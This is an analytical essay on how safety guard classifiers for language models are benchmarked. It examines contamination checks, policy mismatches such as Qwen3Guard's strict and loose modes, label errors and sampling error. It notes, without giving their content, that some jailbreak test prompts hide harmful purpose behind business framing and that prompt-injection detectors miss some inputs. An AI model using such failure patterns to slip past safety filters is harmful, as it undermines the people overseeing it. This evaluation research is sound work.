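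Removing items that overlap with the training data doesn't make an in-distribution test independent. Oblakov and colleagues trained their guard on WildGuardMix, and removing overlapping items from WildGuardTest changed its score by less than half a point. They still left WildGuardTest out of their results tables, explaining that it isn't an independent check because of that training.

In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a weaker search to support a stronger conclusion. They trained a guard for AI agents and found no sequences of ten or more words shared between the training data and their tests. They concluded that the results reflected generalisation, not memorisation.

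That search rules out long verbatim copies, but it can miss paraphrases. Consider these two harmless prompts:

- "How can I stop a Python process that is using too much memory on my laptop?"
- "My laptop has run out of memory because of a Python program. How do I end it?"

They ask almost the same thing but share no more than two consecutive words. This matters here because GPT-5.4 had rewritten many of the training tasks. A search for shared ten-word sequences also can't find a copied prompt of fewer than ten words, whereas Oblakov and colleagues checked short items for exact matches. New items from the same process as the training data may not share any long sequence with it either. Sun and colleagues took their training tasks from different benchmarks than their tests, so there is no particular reason to suspect copying. But the search alone can't show that the guard would do equally well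 on unfamiliar tasks.

### Tests on new prompts

Another approach is to test existing guards on unpublished prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. According to the abstract, all ten did worse on the new prompts, although the results table lists only nine models. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, but its accuracy also fell the most on the new ones.

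These falls are partly due to a different mix of prompts. About 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A guard that rarely flags anything gets most harmless prompts right, so its accuracy drops when there are fewer of them, even if its behaviour doesn't change. (The paper's table of sources adds up to 1,545 prompts, not 1,445, apparently because it includes 100 harmless prompts that the other totals leave out.)

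The last column below estimates this effect from Young's published figures. It shows how far each guard's accuracy would have fallen if it had recognised harmful and harmless prompts at its usual rates.

| Guard | Public prompts | New prompts | Fall in points | Fall expected from the mix alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 3 |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 4 |
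| Nemotron-Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 14 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 16 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 3 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 20 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 24 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 2 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 5 |

The mix explains nearly all of the fall for Llama Guard 3 8B, which caught only about 22% of harmful prompts overall. It explains very little of the fall for Qwen3Guard, which, by the same figures, caught about 91% of the harmful public prompts but only about 30% of the harmful new ones.

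The small sample doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's result either. Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 points for the 145 new prompts, far less than the fall. But that margin covers only chance variation among prompts of this kind. Young designed them around particular styles of attack, so other new prompts could give quite different results.

The new prompts are also harder. Young describes the prompts from JailbreakBench, one of the public sources, as openly harmful requests, while many of the new ones hide their purpose behind a business or research setting. The guards' combined error rate was 96.8% on the business prompts and between 9% and 28% on the JailbreakBench categories. When guards from several companies all fail on the same kind of prompt, difficulty is a simpler explanation than memorisation of the public tests. Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have overfitted to public benchmarks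 or been trained on them, but acknowledges that the results can't prove contamination.

A better test for memorisation would use new prompts that are as hard as the old ones. Angulo and colleagues recommend deciding before scoring how to alter the prompts without changing the task, such as by using different names and numbers. Testers would then report scores on both the original and the altered prompts. A large drop on the altered prompts would suggest that the model had relied on familiar wording.

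Young also suggests that smaller guards may generalise better, partly because Llama Guard 3 1B scored 51.0% on the new prompts and the 8B version scored 24.8%. But the 1B model flags 36% of harmless prompts, compared with 3% for the 8B model. Frequent flagging raises accuracy on the new prompts, where flagging everything would score 93%, far higher than any guard in the table. The two ShieldGemma models flag harmless prompts at similarly low rates, and the larger one does slightly better.

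### GuardNet and the detector that fell to zero

Neves and colleagues report an even larger drop for protectai-v2, a 184M detector. It had an F1 of 1.000 on a test from their company, Quickium, and 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. They interpret this as evidence of memorisation. They were comparing protectai-v2 and other models with Quickium's GuardNet, a 47M detector of prompt injection and jailbreaks that averages the scores of three small neural networks.

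It is unlikely that protectai-v2 memorised the test items. A language model wrote the first test's 50 items for the company, so protectai-v2 can't have trained on them unless the language model reproduced published attacks. Neves and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may have reproduced known attack patterns. That would make the first test in-distribution, but it wouldn't mean that protectai-v2 had memorised the answers.

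A more likely explanation for the zero is that protectai-v2 was built to detect something the second test doesn't contain. It detects prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a chatbot's instructions. Half of the JailbreakBench prompts are harmless requests and half are harmful ones, and the harmful ones are direct requests for something dangerous, with no attempt to override anything. A prompt injection detector should let them through, and protectai-v2 flagged none of them. Its AUROC on this test was 0.600, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, which is consistent with this explanation. A specialised jailbreak detector in the same comparison also did badly, with an F1 of 0.137.

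The zero for protectai-v2 is also questionable. Neves and colleagues describe these F1 scores as the best each model achieved at any threshold. But a threshold low enough to flag every prompt gives an F1 of 0.667 on a balanced test, so the best score can't be lower than that. They probably scored protectai-v2 at a fixed threshold, or over a range that didn't go low enough, while GuardNet's 0.714 comes from its best threshold. GuardNet's score is less than 0.05 above the score for flagging everything, and it wrongly flags 53% of the harmless prompts.

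Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, two general models, scored 0.828 and 0.807 on the same prompts. This suggests that they recognise harmful requests better than GuardNet does, but the scores are little evidence of which model is best at detecting prompt injection. To find out whether protectai-v2 had memorised known attacks, Neves and colleagues would need to test it on new prompt injections, mixed with harmless prompts of similar length and style. If it still did well, memorisation would be a poor explanation for the zero.

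## What happens when the model and the test define harm differently?

*YuFeng-XGuard* gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot for three selling points for a mousetrap, stressing that it can catch weasels. The model's built-in policy lists 28 categories of harm, from drug crimes to defamation. None of them covers traps, so the prompt is harmless under that policy. An online shop, however, might forbid adverts for hunting tools. When the developers added such a rule to the model's instructions, the model flagged the prompt with a confidence of 0.67.

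A flag can be correct under a classifier's own policy but count as a false alarm under the test's, so a classifier can lose points by following its policy correctly. Suppose 500 of a test's 1,000 prompts are harmful under the test's policy. Classifier A perfectly applies a stricter policy, which also forbids 100 of the other 500. On the test, it has a precision of 83% (500/600), a recall of 100% and an F1 of 90.9. Classifier B has the same policy as the test but misses 30 harmful prompts and wrongly flags 30 harmless ones. Its F1 is 94.0, so it ranks above A, even though A made no mistakes under its own policy. If B is also the smaller model, its maker can truthfully report that it beats a larger one.

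### Llama Guard's three scoring methods

Inan and colleagues described this problem in 2023, when they compared Llama Guard with existing moderation services. Llama Guard had a category for guns and illegal weapons, Perspective API had none, and each test set followed its own policy. Markov and colleagues had earlier tried to match the categories of different systems, but Inan and colleagues objected that some categories have no counterpart and that other matches are subjective. Even two systems with identical categories can differ on which text they forbid.

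The first of three scoring methods counts a flag in any category. A text's score is the highest of its category scores, so a text that gets 0.1 for hate, 0.7 for violence and 0.2 for self-harm scores 0.7. A service therefore gets full credit even if it flags a drug recipe as hate speech. This method helps classifiers with broad categories on tests that define harm broadly, but on a test with a narrow definition, the extra categories cause false alarms.

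The second method tests one category against everything else. When the category is guns, the classifier is instructed to flag only guns, and a request for help with arson counts as a negative. Only a classifier that accepts instructions can adapt to each category this way, so Inan and colleagues used this method for Llama Guard.

The third method tests one category against benign text only, leaving out harmful items from the other categories. Inan and colleagues used it for the outside services because they could not easily match the services' fixed categories to the test's. They warned that it can give optimistic results, since it removes hard cases. When the category is explosives, for example, a request for help with arson is much harder to rule out than a request for a cake recipe.

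The size of this effect follows from the makeup of Meta's dataset, in which 166 of the 13,997 prompts concern guns. A detector could recognise every harmful prompt but be unable to tell one category from another.

| Scoring method | Positives | Negatives | Precision of the imaginary detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any category | 6,769 | 7,228 | 100% |
| Guns against all | 166 | 13,831 | 2.5% |
| Guns against benign | 166 | 7,228 | 100% |

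The method therefore favoured the outside services in the category-by-category comparison, but they still did very badly on categories they lacked. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve for prompts. The last column is the score for ranking the prompts at random, which is roughly the share of positives.

| Category | Llama Guard | OpenAI's service | Perspective API | Random ranking |
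|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns and illegal weapons | 0.798 | 0.035 | 0.054 | 0.02 |
| Controlled substances | 0.944 | 0.085 | 0.110 | 0.07 |
| Self-harm | 0.842 | 0.417 | 0.107 | 0.01 |

OpenAI's service had a category for self-harm but none for guns or drugs, and it did little better than chance on those two. OpenAI hadn't built it to detect requests for illegal guns, so its scores there are almost no evidence of whether a model of its size could learn to do so.

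A model and a test can also share a category but define harm within it differently. Under Llama Guard's policy, a supportive reply to someone who intends to harm themselves is harmful unless it links to health resources. Another developer could easily have a self-harm category without that rule. Llama Guard's training on data from the same source also contributed to its lead.

### One model with two label policies

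A tester can change what counts as harmful in Qwen3Guard without changing the model, by switching between strict mode, which counts "controversial" text as harmful, and loose mode, which doesn't. Qwen defines text as controversial if its harmfulness depends on context, or if it might count as harmful in some applications but not others.

Few training items were labelled controversial at first, so Qwen labelled more. It split the training data in half and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples. In each pair, one model was more likely to flag borderline text. (Qwen's report contradicts itself about which mix had which effect.) Each pair then labelled the half it hadn't trained on, and Qwen marked an item as controversial when the two predictions conflicted. The label therefore identifies text near the models' boundary between safe and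 unsafe. Reasonable policies differ on some of this text, but some may just be hard to classify, even for annotators who follow the same policy.

The table shows the F1 of the 8B model on English prompts in each mode.

| Test set | Strict | Loose | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | +13.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | +12.5 |
| Aegis (first version) | 91.4 | 76.0 | −15.4 |
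| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | −3.6 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | −2.1 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | −1.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | −3.3 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 | +0.1 |

The strict and loose averages are almost equal, but three of the seven scores change by more than 12 points between modes. By comparison, PolyGuard and WildGuard, the two best outside models, are 1.2 points apart on average, and going from 0.6B to 8B parameters adds 1.5 points in strict mode. In a comparison with seven outside models, switching from strict to loose moves the 8B model from last to second on OpenAI Moderation and from first to fourth on Aegis.

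The outside models show a similar split. ShieldGemma 9B beats WildGuard by 10 points on OpenAI Moderation (82.1 to 72.1) and loses by 19 on Aegis (70.3 to 89.4), so a developer could make either model look better by choosing one of the two tests. On these tests, Qwen3Guard scores close to WildGuard when run in strict mode and closer to ShieldGemma in loose mode.

Qwen attributes the swings to the tests' policies, describing OpenAI Moderation as permissive and Aegis as strict. The share of harmful items is probably another cause. False alarms lower F1 most when harmful items are rare, and loose mode scores higher only on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, the two sets with the smallest share. Suppose strict mode had a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 25% on every test, and loose mode had 80% and 7%. Loose mode would then have the higher F1 on ToxicChat (about 70 to 52) and strict mode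 the higher F1 on Aegis (about 91 to 87), even if both tests had the same policy.

Base rates can't explain the whole swing on Aegis, though. The published scores imply that loose mode catches between 61% and 73% of the harmful Aegis prompts, compared with 97% of the HarmBench ones. So Aegis must contain many prompts that its annotators considered harmful but loose mode lets through.

The swing is even larger on RTP-LX, the test of toxic prompts in many languages. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports that when the YuFeng team ran the 8B Qwen3Guard on it, the model scored 84.8 in strict mode and 48.9 in loose mode. On English responses, the two modes differ by at most 6.3 points. The Qwen team suggests that datasets disagree more about prompts than about responses because some are designed to allow borderline prompts, on the assumption that the chatbot will answer safely, while others are designed to stop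 risky prompts before they reach it.

### Taking the better score on each test

Qwen's headline average of 90.0 for the 8B model uses loose mode for ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation and strict mode for the other five sets. That is almost four points higher than the average when either mode is used for all seven.

One argument for this method is that customers also choose a policy. A company that wants a permissive filter would use loose mode, so a strict-mode score on a permissive test measures a mistake the company wouldn't make. The choices also don't look like luck, because loose mode scores higher on the same two English prompt sets at all three model sizes, and on the Chinese translation of ToxicChat.

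The main objection is that Qwen used the test results to choose the mode and didn't give the other models a similar choice. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard both give graded scores, so Qwen could have tried a strict and a loose threshold for each. Choosing between modes raised the 8B Qwen3Guard's average by 3.7 points over loose mode alone. PolyGuard, at 87.0, would need to gain only 3.0 points to tie with the 8B model, and 1.1 to tie with the 0.6B version's headline average of 88.1.

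Qwen also trained a 4B model without the controversial label, which helps show how much the choice matters. These averages cover the same seven prompt sets.

| 4B model | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Without the controversial label | 85.8 |
| With it, strict mode | 85.6 |
| With it, loose mode | 85.1 |
| With it, better mode on each test | 89.4 |

The extra label raised the average by 3.6 points when Qwen's mode was chosen separately for each test, but didn't raise it at any fixed setting. That flexibility is useful to a customer who knows which policy they want, but the gain isn't evidence that the model recognises harm better than its rivals. In a fairer test, evaluators would choose the mode from each dataset's written guidelines before scoring, and do the same for every model with an adjustable setting.

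Later papers handle the two modes in different ways, so the 8B Qwen3Guard has several scores on the same test. Mistral AI's model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, averages the scores from the two modes.

| Comparison | Mode | Score on OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Better mode on each test | 81.3 |
| *HaloGuard 1.0* | Strict only | 68.8 |
| Mistral AI | Average of the two modes | 74.7 |
| *YuFeng-XGuard* | Both, listed separately | 68.1 and 81.1 |

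Listing the scores for both modes is the most informative. Their average doesn't correspond to any setting a customer could use, and it can make a competing model's lead look larger. Shieldstral scores 81.4 on this test, 6.7 points above Qwen3Guard's average but only 0.1 above its loose-mode score. On ToxicChat, Shieldstral's lead shrinks from 8.5 points over the average to 1.3 over the loose-mode score.

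### Giving the policy to the model

A tester can reduce the mismatch by putting the test's policy in the model's instructions. Inan and colleagues tried this with Llama Guard on the OpenAI Moderation set. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its own policy, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories, and 0.872 when each category also had a description and two to four examples. OpenAI's service scored 0.856, so Llama Guard beat it only with the descriptions and examples.

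This works only if the model follows the policy it receives. To encourage that, Inan and colleagues altered Llama Guard's training examples. In some, they removed categories that the text didn't violate and kept the label. In others, they removed every category that the text did violate and changed the label to "safe". The same text could then have the label "safe" or "unsafe", depending on which categories were listed.

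YuFeng-XGuard went further with its 8B model, using examples that added, widened or narrowed a category. It tested the model on new rules for an online shop and, separately, on changes to existing categories. The table compares the model with gpt-oss-safeguard and two general models from the Qwen3 family.

| Model | F1, new rules | Recall, changed categories | Precision, changed categories | F1, changed categories |
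|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

All four models do worse when the definition of a familiar category changes. They still catch most violations, but between 35% and 48% of their flags are wrong. If half the items broke the rules, a classifier that flagged everything would score 0.67, the same as gpt-oss-safeguard. A model may therefore fail to apply the policy it is given, especially where the policy conflicts with what the model learned in training.

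Giving models the test's policy can also make the comparison unfair in a different way. YuFeng-XGuard was trained on the kinds of rule change that the tests contain. And when only some of the models in a comparison can accept a policy, those models get information that the others can't use. Such a comparison is reasonable for a customer who wants to know which model will follow their own policy, but it is weaker evidence that a model with a fixed policy is worse at recognising harm.

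A developer can get a similar advantage by adopting a test's policy during training. YuFeng-XGuard takes its categories from S-Eval, a safety benchmark, and S-Eval data was also an important part of its training set. In classifying responses, its 8B version averages 85.7 and the 8B Qwen3Guard in loose mode averages 82.6. Without the S-Eval responses, Qwen3Guard leads by 85.9 to 84.9. These scores don't show how much of YuFeng-XGuard's advantage on S-Eval comes from sharing the test's policy and how much comes from training on similar text.

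### Turning datasets into yes-or-no questions

Mismatched policies also cause problems in training. If two datasets give similar texts opposite labels, a model trained on both gets contradictory examples. The YuFeng developers relabelled their data under one policy and removed some of the samples whose labels flipped, about 10% of the data. Mistral tried to preserve the datasets' different standards and tell the model which one applied.

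Each of the 54.1 million training examples described in *Shieldstral* has an instruction, a question and the content to judge. The instruction sets the context and the level of strictness. Mistral used strict instructions for jailbreak data, moderate ones for hate speech and lenient ones for data about the quality of responses. The question names the harm, for example whether the content promotes violence, and the model answers yes or no. A borderline text can therefore be a "yes" in one dataset and a "no" in another without contradiction.

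The model could still learn to ignore the question and say yes to anything harmful. To prevent this, Mistral paired harmful texts with questions about harms they didn't contain, so the right answer was no. It also used a language model to rewrite harmless texts so that they broke one rule but not a closely related one, which produced about 4.4 million examples.

Mistral measured the effect of these rewritten examples on a validation set with unfamiliar categories.

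| Training | Precision | Recall | F1, unfamiliar categories | F1, Aegis 2.0 validation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public text and image data | 90.8 | 46.0 | 61.1 | 88.5 |
| With rewritten examples added | 75.9 | 95.0 | 84.4 | 87.1 |
| Final merged model | 92.0 | 85.7 | 88.7 | 88.0 |

About 62% of the items in the unfamiliar set are positive, so flagging everything would give an F1 of about 77. Much of the gain from 61.1 to 84.4 came from flagging more items. The final model, which merges the weights of three versions, is a clearer improvement because its precision and recall are both high. The rewritten examples also slightly lowered the score on Aegis 2.0, so a model that adapts better to new policies can score lower on an ordinary benchmark.

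Mistral's format removes many of the contradictions from training, but it can give Shieldstral an advantage in testing. If a test comes from one of the training datasets, Shieldstral can use an instruction with the matching strictness to apply that dataset's standard, while a classifier with a fixed policy has no such instruction to use.

The unfairness is more obvious in Mistral's own test of adaptability. Each question comes with some texts that contain the harm it asks about and others that contain a related harm instead. For example, the related harm for a question about physical violence is kidnapping. A guard with a fixed policy would be right to flag both kinds of text, but the test counts flagging the related harm as an error. With equal numbers of each kind, a guard that flagged every text would get an F1 of 66.7.

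The table compares scores on two of the test's twelve broad categories with scores on an ordinary benchmark. The second column uses Mistral's classification of the models.

| Model | Accepts a new policy | WildGuardTest prompts | Physical harm | Privacy violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, average of modes | No | 88.2 | 62.6 | 69.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | No | 74.3 | 55.1 | 1.0 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Yes | 46.0 | 87.4 | 96.7 |
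| Nemotron 3.5 4B | Yes | 84.4 | 94.2 | 93.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Yes | 87.3 | 91.4 | 96.4 |
| Shieldstral 3B | Yes | 88.1 | 90.0 | 93.3 |

Qwen3Guard's scores are close to the 66.7 a classifier would get by flagging everything, as expected of a guard that treats both kinds of text as harmful. ShieldGemma ranks last on WildGuardTest but first on privacy violations. The test's design doesn't explain Llama Guard 4's score of 1.0, which a classifier can get only by missing nearly all the violations or raising a huge number of false alarms.

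These results are useful for choosing a model that has to follow a custom policy, but they shouldn't count against the fixed guards in a claim about general safety performance. Although Mistral used different categories and language models for the test than for the training data, it built both by asking a model to write texts that break one rule but not a closely related one. Shieldstral was therefore trained on this kind of problem, and the other models may not have been.

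### Tests with an explicit or shared policy

Test makers could remove much of the mismatch by agreeing on one policy. MLCommons, an industry consortium, has published a standard list of hazards, but *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, notes that many organisations still use their own definitions. Test makers could also relabel existing tests. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combines 32,460 items from nine public datasets, including ToxicChat and Aegis 2.0, and relabels them under 15 shared categories, using several language models and human reviewers.

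An average over the relabelled items makes more sense than one over datasets with conflicting standards, but it favours classifiers whose policies resemble the one used for relabelling. *CourtGuard* (2026), which checked samples from several benchmarks against a common policy, points out that a changed label doesn't necessarily mean the original was wrong. The first annotators may have followed a different policy, or judged only the prompt where the new policy also covers the response.

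POLY-GUARD, the benchmark by Kang and colleagues, takes its standards from more than 150 real policy documents in eight domains, including finance, law and social media. GPT-4o helped extract over 1,000 specific rules from them. Language models with weak or no safety training then wrote requests that broke each rule and safe requests on the same topics. Readers can trace a label to a written rule, which few other safety tests allow. Most of the documents come from Western institutions and global platforms, so the benchmark covers other countries' rules less well.

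The scores still depend heavily on whether a classifier's own policy covers the domain. The table gives F1 for six of the 19 systems.

| System | Social media messaging | Finance | Law | EU AI Act | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text moderation service | 11.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Azure Content Safety | 20.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 46.7 | 46.9 | 48.1 | 50.4 | 51.8 |
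| Llama Guard 3 8B | 61.2 | 49.6 | 44.2 | 37.0 | 81.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 62.1 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 5.3 | 83.5 |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 71.1 | 90.4 | 80.2 | 67.9 | 85.0 |

Azure's service checks for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and OpenAI's categories are similar. Neither has a category for insider trading or forged evidence, so their policies would produce a score near zero in finance or law. POLY-GUARD makes the test's standard clear, but a fixed classifier still applies its own.

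The mismatch can make a useless small model look better than a larger one. Kang and colleagues report that Llama Guard 3 1B has a higher average F1 than the 8B version (0.485 to 0.423), and cite this as evidence that scale alone doesn't guarantee better moderation. But POLY-GUARD has about equal numbers of safe and unsafe items, and the 1B model's published scores imply a precision of about 50% in every domain in the table. It therefore flags safe items about as often as unsafe ones, which is no better than chance. In cybersecurity, the 8B model catches 70% of the unsafe items with an implied precision of 98%. Its average is lower because it catches few of the violations in domains such as code generation and human resources, while random guessing gets an F1 of about 0.5 in every domain.

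Another approach is to measure adaptation directly by changing the policy between training and testing. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) does this for images, using five policies with different sets of categories. It trains a guard under one policy, then tests it under that policy and under others it hasn't seen. A developer can then report the two results separately, so that a model that has learned one definition of harm well doesn't appear to have learned them all.

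## How far do wrong labels and small test sets blur a difference?

Even when a classifier and a test follow the same policy, annotators can apply that policy wrongly, and the test set is only a sample. Both problems matter most when scores are close. WildGuard beats GPT-4 by 88.9 to 87.9 on the roughly 1,700 prompts in WildGuardTest, but a few dozen wrong labels or a different sample could reverse that order.

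### How people labelled WildGuardTest

Rao and colleagues recruited annotators through Prolific, an online service for paid research participants, and kept those who agreed with the researchers on at least 80% of a screening task. For each prompt–response pair, three annotators judged whether the prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether it was a refusal. They could also answer "unsure". The majority answer became the label, and the researchers removed items on which no two annotators agreed.

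Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two annotators (0 is again chance agreement), was 0.55 for prompt harm, 0.50 for response harm and 0.72 for refusals. About 46% of the prompts are harmful, so two people labelling at random at that rate would agree about half the time. A kappa of 0.55 therefore means two annotators agreed on roughly 78% of prompts. They agreed on about 86% of responses, but kappa is lower because most responses are harmless, which raises chance agreement to about 72%.

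A majority vote removes many individual mistakes. If each annotator independently got 13% of prompts wrong, two of them would agree on about 78%, and the majority would be wrong on 4% to 5%. The majority's real error rate before any further checking was probably higher, because annotators tend to make mistakes on the same difficult prompts.

A detailed written policy may help annotators agree. Annotators for WildGuardTest had a list of kinds of harm and instructions to use common sense about anything it left out. For *CourtGuard*, three annotators applied the MLCommons policy to chatbot responses produced by nine kinds of attack, and their kappa was 0.79. But those responses may have been easier to judge.

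Some prompts in WildGuardTest may have no agreed label. The paper's breakdown by category adds up to 754 harmful prompts and 945 harmless ones. The calibration study by Liu, Huang and colleagues also has 754 harmful prompts but 971 harmless ones. The extra 26 would make sense if that study counted prompts without an agreed label as harmless. They are 1.5% of the set, which is more than the 17 prompts that make up a one-point gap in accuracy.

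### A check that favours the checker

After the vote, Rao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on the test set and inspected the items on which it disagreed with the annotators. This can find wrong labels without rechecking every item, but it misses those that GPT-4 agrees with.

Suppose the annotators mislabelled 75 of 1,700 prompts. GPT-4 and another model each judge 60 of those 75 correctly, and their mistakes are independent. GPT-4's 60 correct verdicts conflict with the labels, so the researchers find and fix those labels, but nobody checks the other 15.

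| | Prompts | GPT-4 marked correct | Other model marked correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels fixed | 60 | 60 | 48 |
| Wrong labels remaining | 15 | 15 | 3 |
| Total | 75 | 75 | 51 |

The models are equally accurate, but GPT-4 is scored correct on 24 more prompts, a lead of 1.4 points. The check still improved the labels, leaving only 15 of the 75 errors. The researchers could have reduced the bias by also checking a random sample of the prompts on which GPT-4 agreed with the annotators.

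A model trained on GPT-4's labels will probably share some of GPT-4's mistakes, and therefore some of this advantage. GPT-4 labelled 9,491 of WildGuard's training prompts and helped to filter others, so the check may have helped WildGuard against models such as Llama Guard. But it would have helped GPT-4 more directly, so it probably doesn't explain WildGuard's one-point lead over GPT-4. The number of labels changed would show how large the effect could be, but Rao and colleagues don't report it.

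### Random errors and shared errors

Random label errors make classifiers look more alike. Suppose a fraction e of the labels are wrong and a classifier's true accuracy is a. The test marks its verdict correct if the verdict and label are both right or both wrong:

Measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

The first e is the same for every classifier, so it cancels when we subtract one score from another:

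Measured gap = true gap × (1 − 2e)

With 10% of labels wrong, classifiers with true accuracies of 90% and 80% score 82% and 74%. Their 10-point gap looks like 8 points, and even a perfect classifier scores only 90%.

The smaller gap is also harder to distinguish from chance. The uncertainty in the gap depends mainly on how often the two classifiers give different verdicts, and wrong labels don't change that. Detecting the same true gap with 10% of labels wrong therefore takes about 1.56 times as many items (1/0.8²).

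The formula applies to accuracy. Label errors can have a larger effect on recall measured at a strict false-positive rate. If ten of 1,000 items labeled harmless are actually harmful, a good classifier will give those ten high scores. They will count as false positives and reach a 1% limit even if the classifier has made no real mistakes.

Errors shared by the training and test labels can even reverse a ranking. Suppose one labeller produces both sets and gets 10% of the labels wrong in a consistent way. One classifier judges harm correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the labeller's. Another matches the labeller's verdict 95% of the time, whether or not the labeller is right. The second classifier will score higher on the test, although the first judges harm more accurately.

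| Classifier | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges harm correctly 95% of the time | 95% | 86% |
| Copies the labeller 95% of the time | 86% | 95% |

The copier scores nine points higher even though it is actually nine points worse. Random errors in training labels do less harm because they contain no pattern to learn. Na corrupted a large fraction of LeanGuard's training labels and found that its F1 fell only a little.

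This matters for small classifiers because many of them learn from a larger model's labels. Qwen used votes by its own large models to label much of its training data. But people labelled most of the English tests, so copying those models' peculiar mistakes should help little there. The risk is greater when a model also labels the test. *PolyGuard* (2025), the paper on the multilingual guard, describes using GPT-4o to label the prompts in two test sets, XSafety and MultiJail. Scores on those sets measure agreement with GPT-4o, so any classifier trained on GPT-4o's labels has an advantage.

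### What relabelling studies find

Several developers have rechecked test labels that their own classifiers disagreed with. For *HaloGuard 1.0*, Astroware reviewed 1,420 apparent failures and concluded that the label was wrong in 51.5% of them. The share was 77% for items labeled harmful that the guard had missed, but only 3% for false alarms. One prompt labeled harmful was a request for a joke about men, and another was a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you". Correcting the labels raised the 0.8B model's F1 from 90.9 to 95.3.

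The corrected scores are much too favourable to Astroware's guard to be compared with other guards' scores. Astroware reviewed only items that its guard had apparently got wrong, so it couldn't find items where a wrong label had matched the guard's answer and raised its score. It also judged the labels against its own policy, so some of the "mislabels" reflect differences of policy rather than errors. The corrected results include no other company's guard, although the same corrections would probably have raised other guards' scores too.

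The paper calls the corrected figures conservative because the review didn't cover every failure. But Astroware didn't review the guard's apparent successes, so that description isn't justified. Removing random label errors should widen a real gap, but this correction shrinks the F1 gap between the 4B and 0.8B versions from 1.2 points to 0.6. Re-marking only apparent failures as correct can easily shrink a gap, because the weaker model has more of them.

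*GLiGuard* similarly attributes a substantial share of its guard's apparent errors to ambiguous or wrong labels. Its examples include prompts about covert poisoning or planned theft that were labeled safe but arguably should be flagged. Astroware, however, found very few wrong labels among its guard's false alarms. The two reviews differ in policy and method, so neither gives a reliable estimate of how many test labels are wrong.

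*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) used a better method, choosing items regardless of whether a particular guard had failed on them. Two general models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, relabelled 25 items from each of six datasets without seeing the original labels. The table gives their agreement (Cohen's kappa) with the original labels and with each other for the three datasets that also appear in many guard comparisons.

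| Dataset | GPT-5.5 and labels | Claude and labels | GPT-5.5 and Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| BeaverTails | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Aegis | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.91 |

On a balanced sample of 25, these figures mean the judges disagreed with about four or five of the Aegis labels and at most one of the WildGuard labels. If a fifth of the Aegis labels were wrong at random, a 10-point accuracy gap would be measured as 6 points. But four disagreements in 25 are compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 6% to 35%, and finding no disagreements in 25 wouldn't rule out a 10% error rate. The two judges could also make the same mistakes, or interpret the policy differently from the Aegis annotators.

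Correcting labels often changes scores more than rankings. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) compared rankings of image-recognition models before and after correcting labels on a sample of ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult images. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.90. Without ties, that means about one pair of models in 20 changed order. This is reassuring for models whose scores are far apart, but a claimed match involves models with similar scores. The result also may not hold for safety labels.

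### Sampling error

Suppose a larger and a smaller classifier classify the same 1,700 prompts, and this time all the test labels are correct. The larger model alone is right on 77 prompts, and the smaller alone on 60. The larger model therefore leads by 17 prompts, or one percentage point of accuracy.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each item. For right-or-wrong scores, this paired method gives a standard error of

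√(77 + 60 − 17²/1,700) / 1,700 ≈ 0.69 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −0.3 to 2.3 points. So the larger model could be more than two points better on prompts of this kind, or slightly worse.

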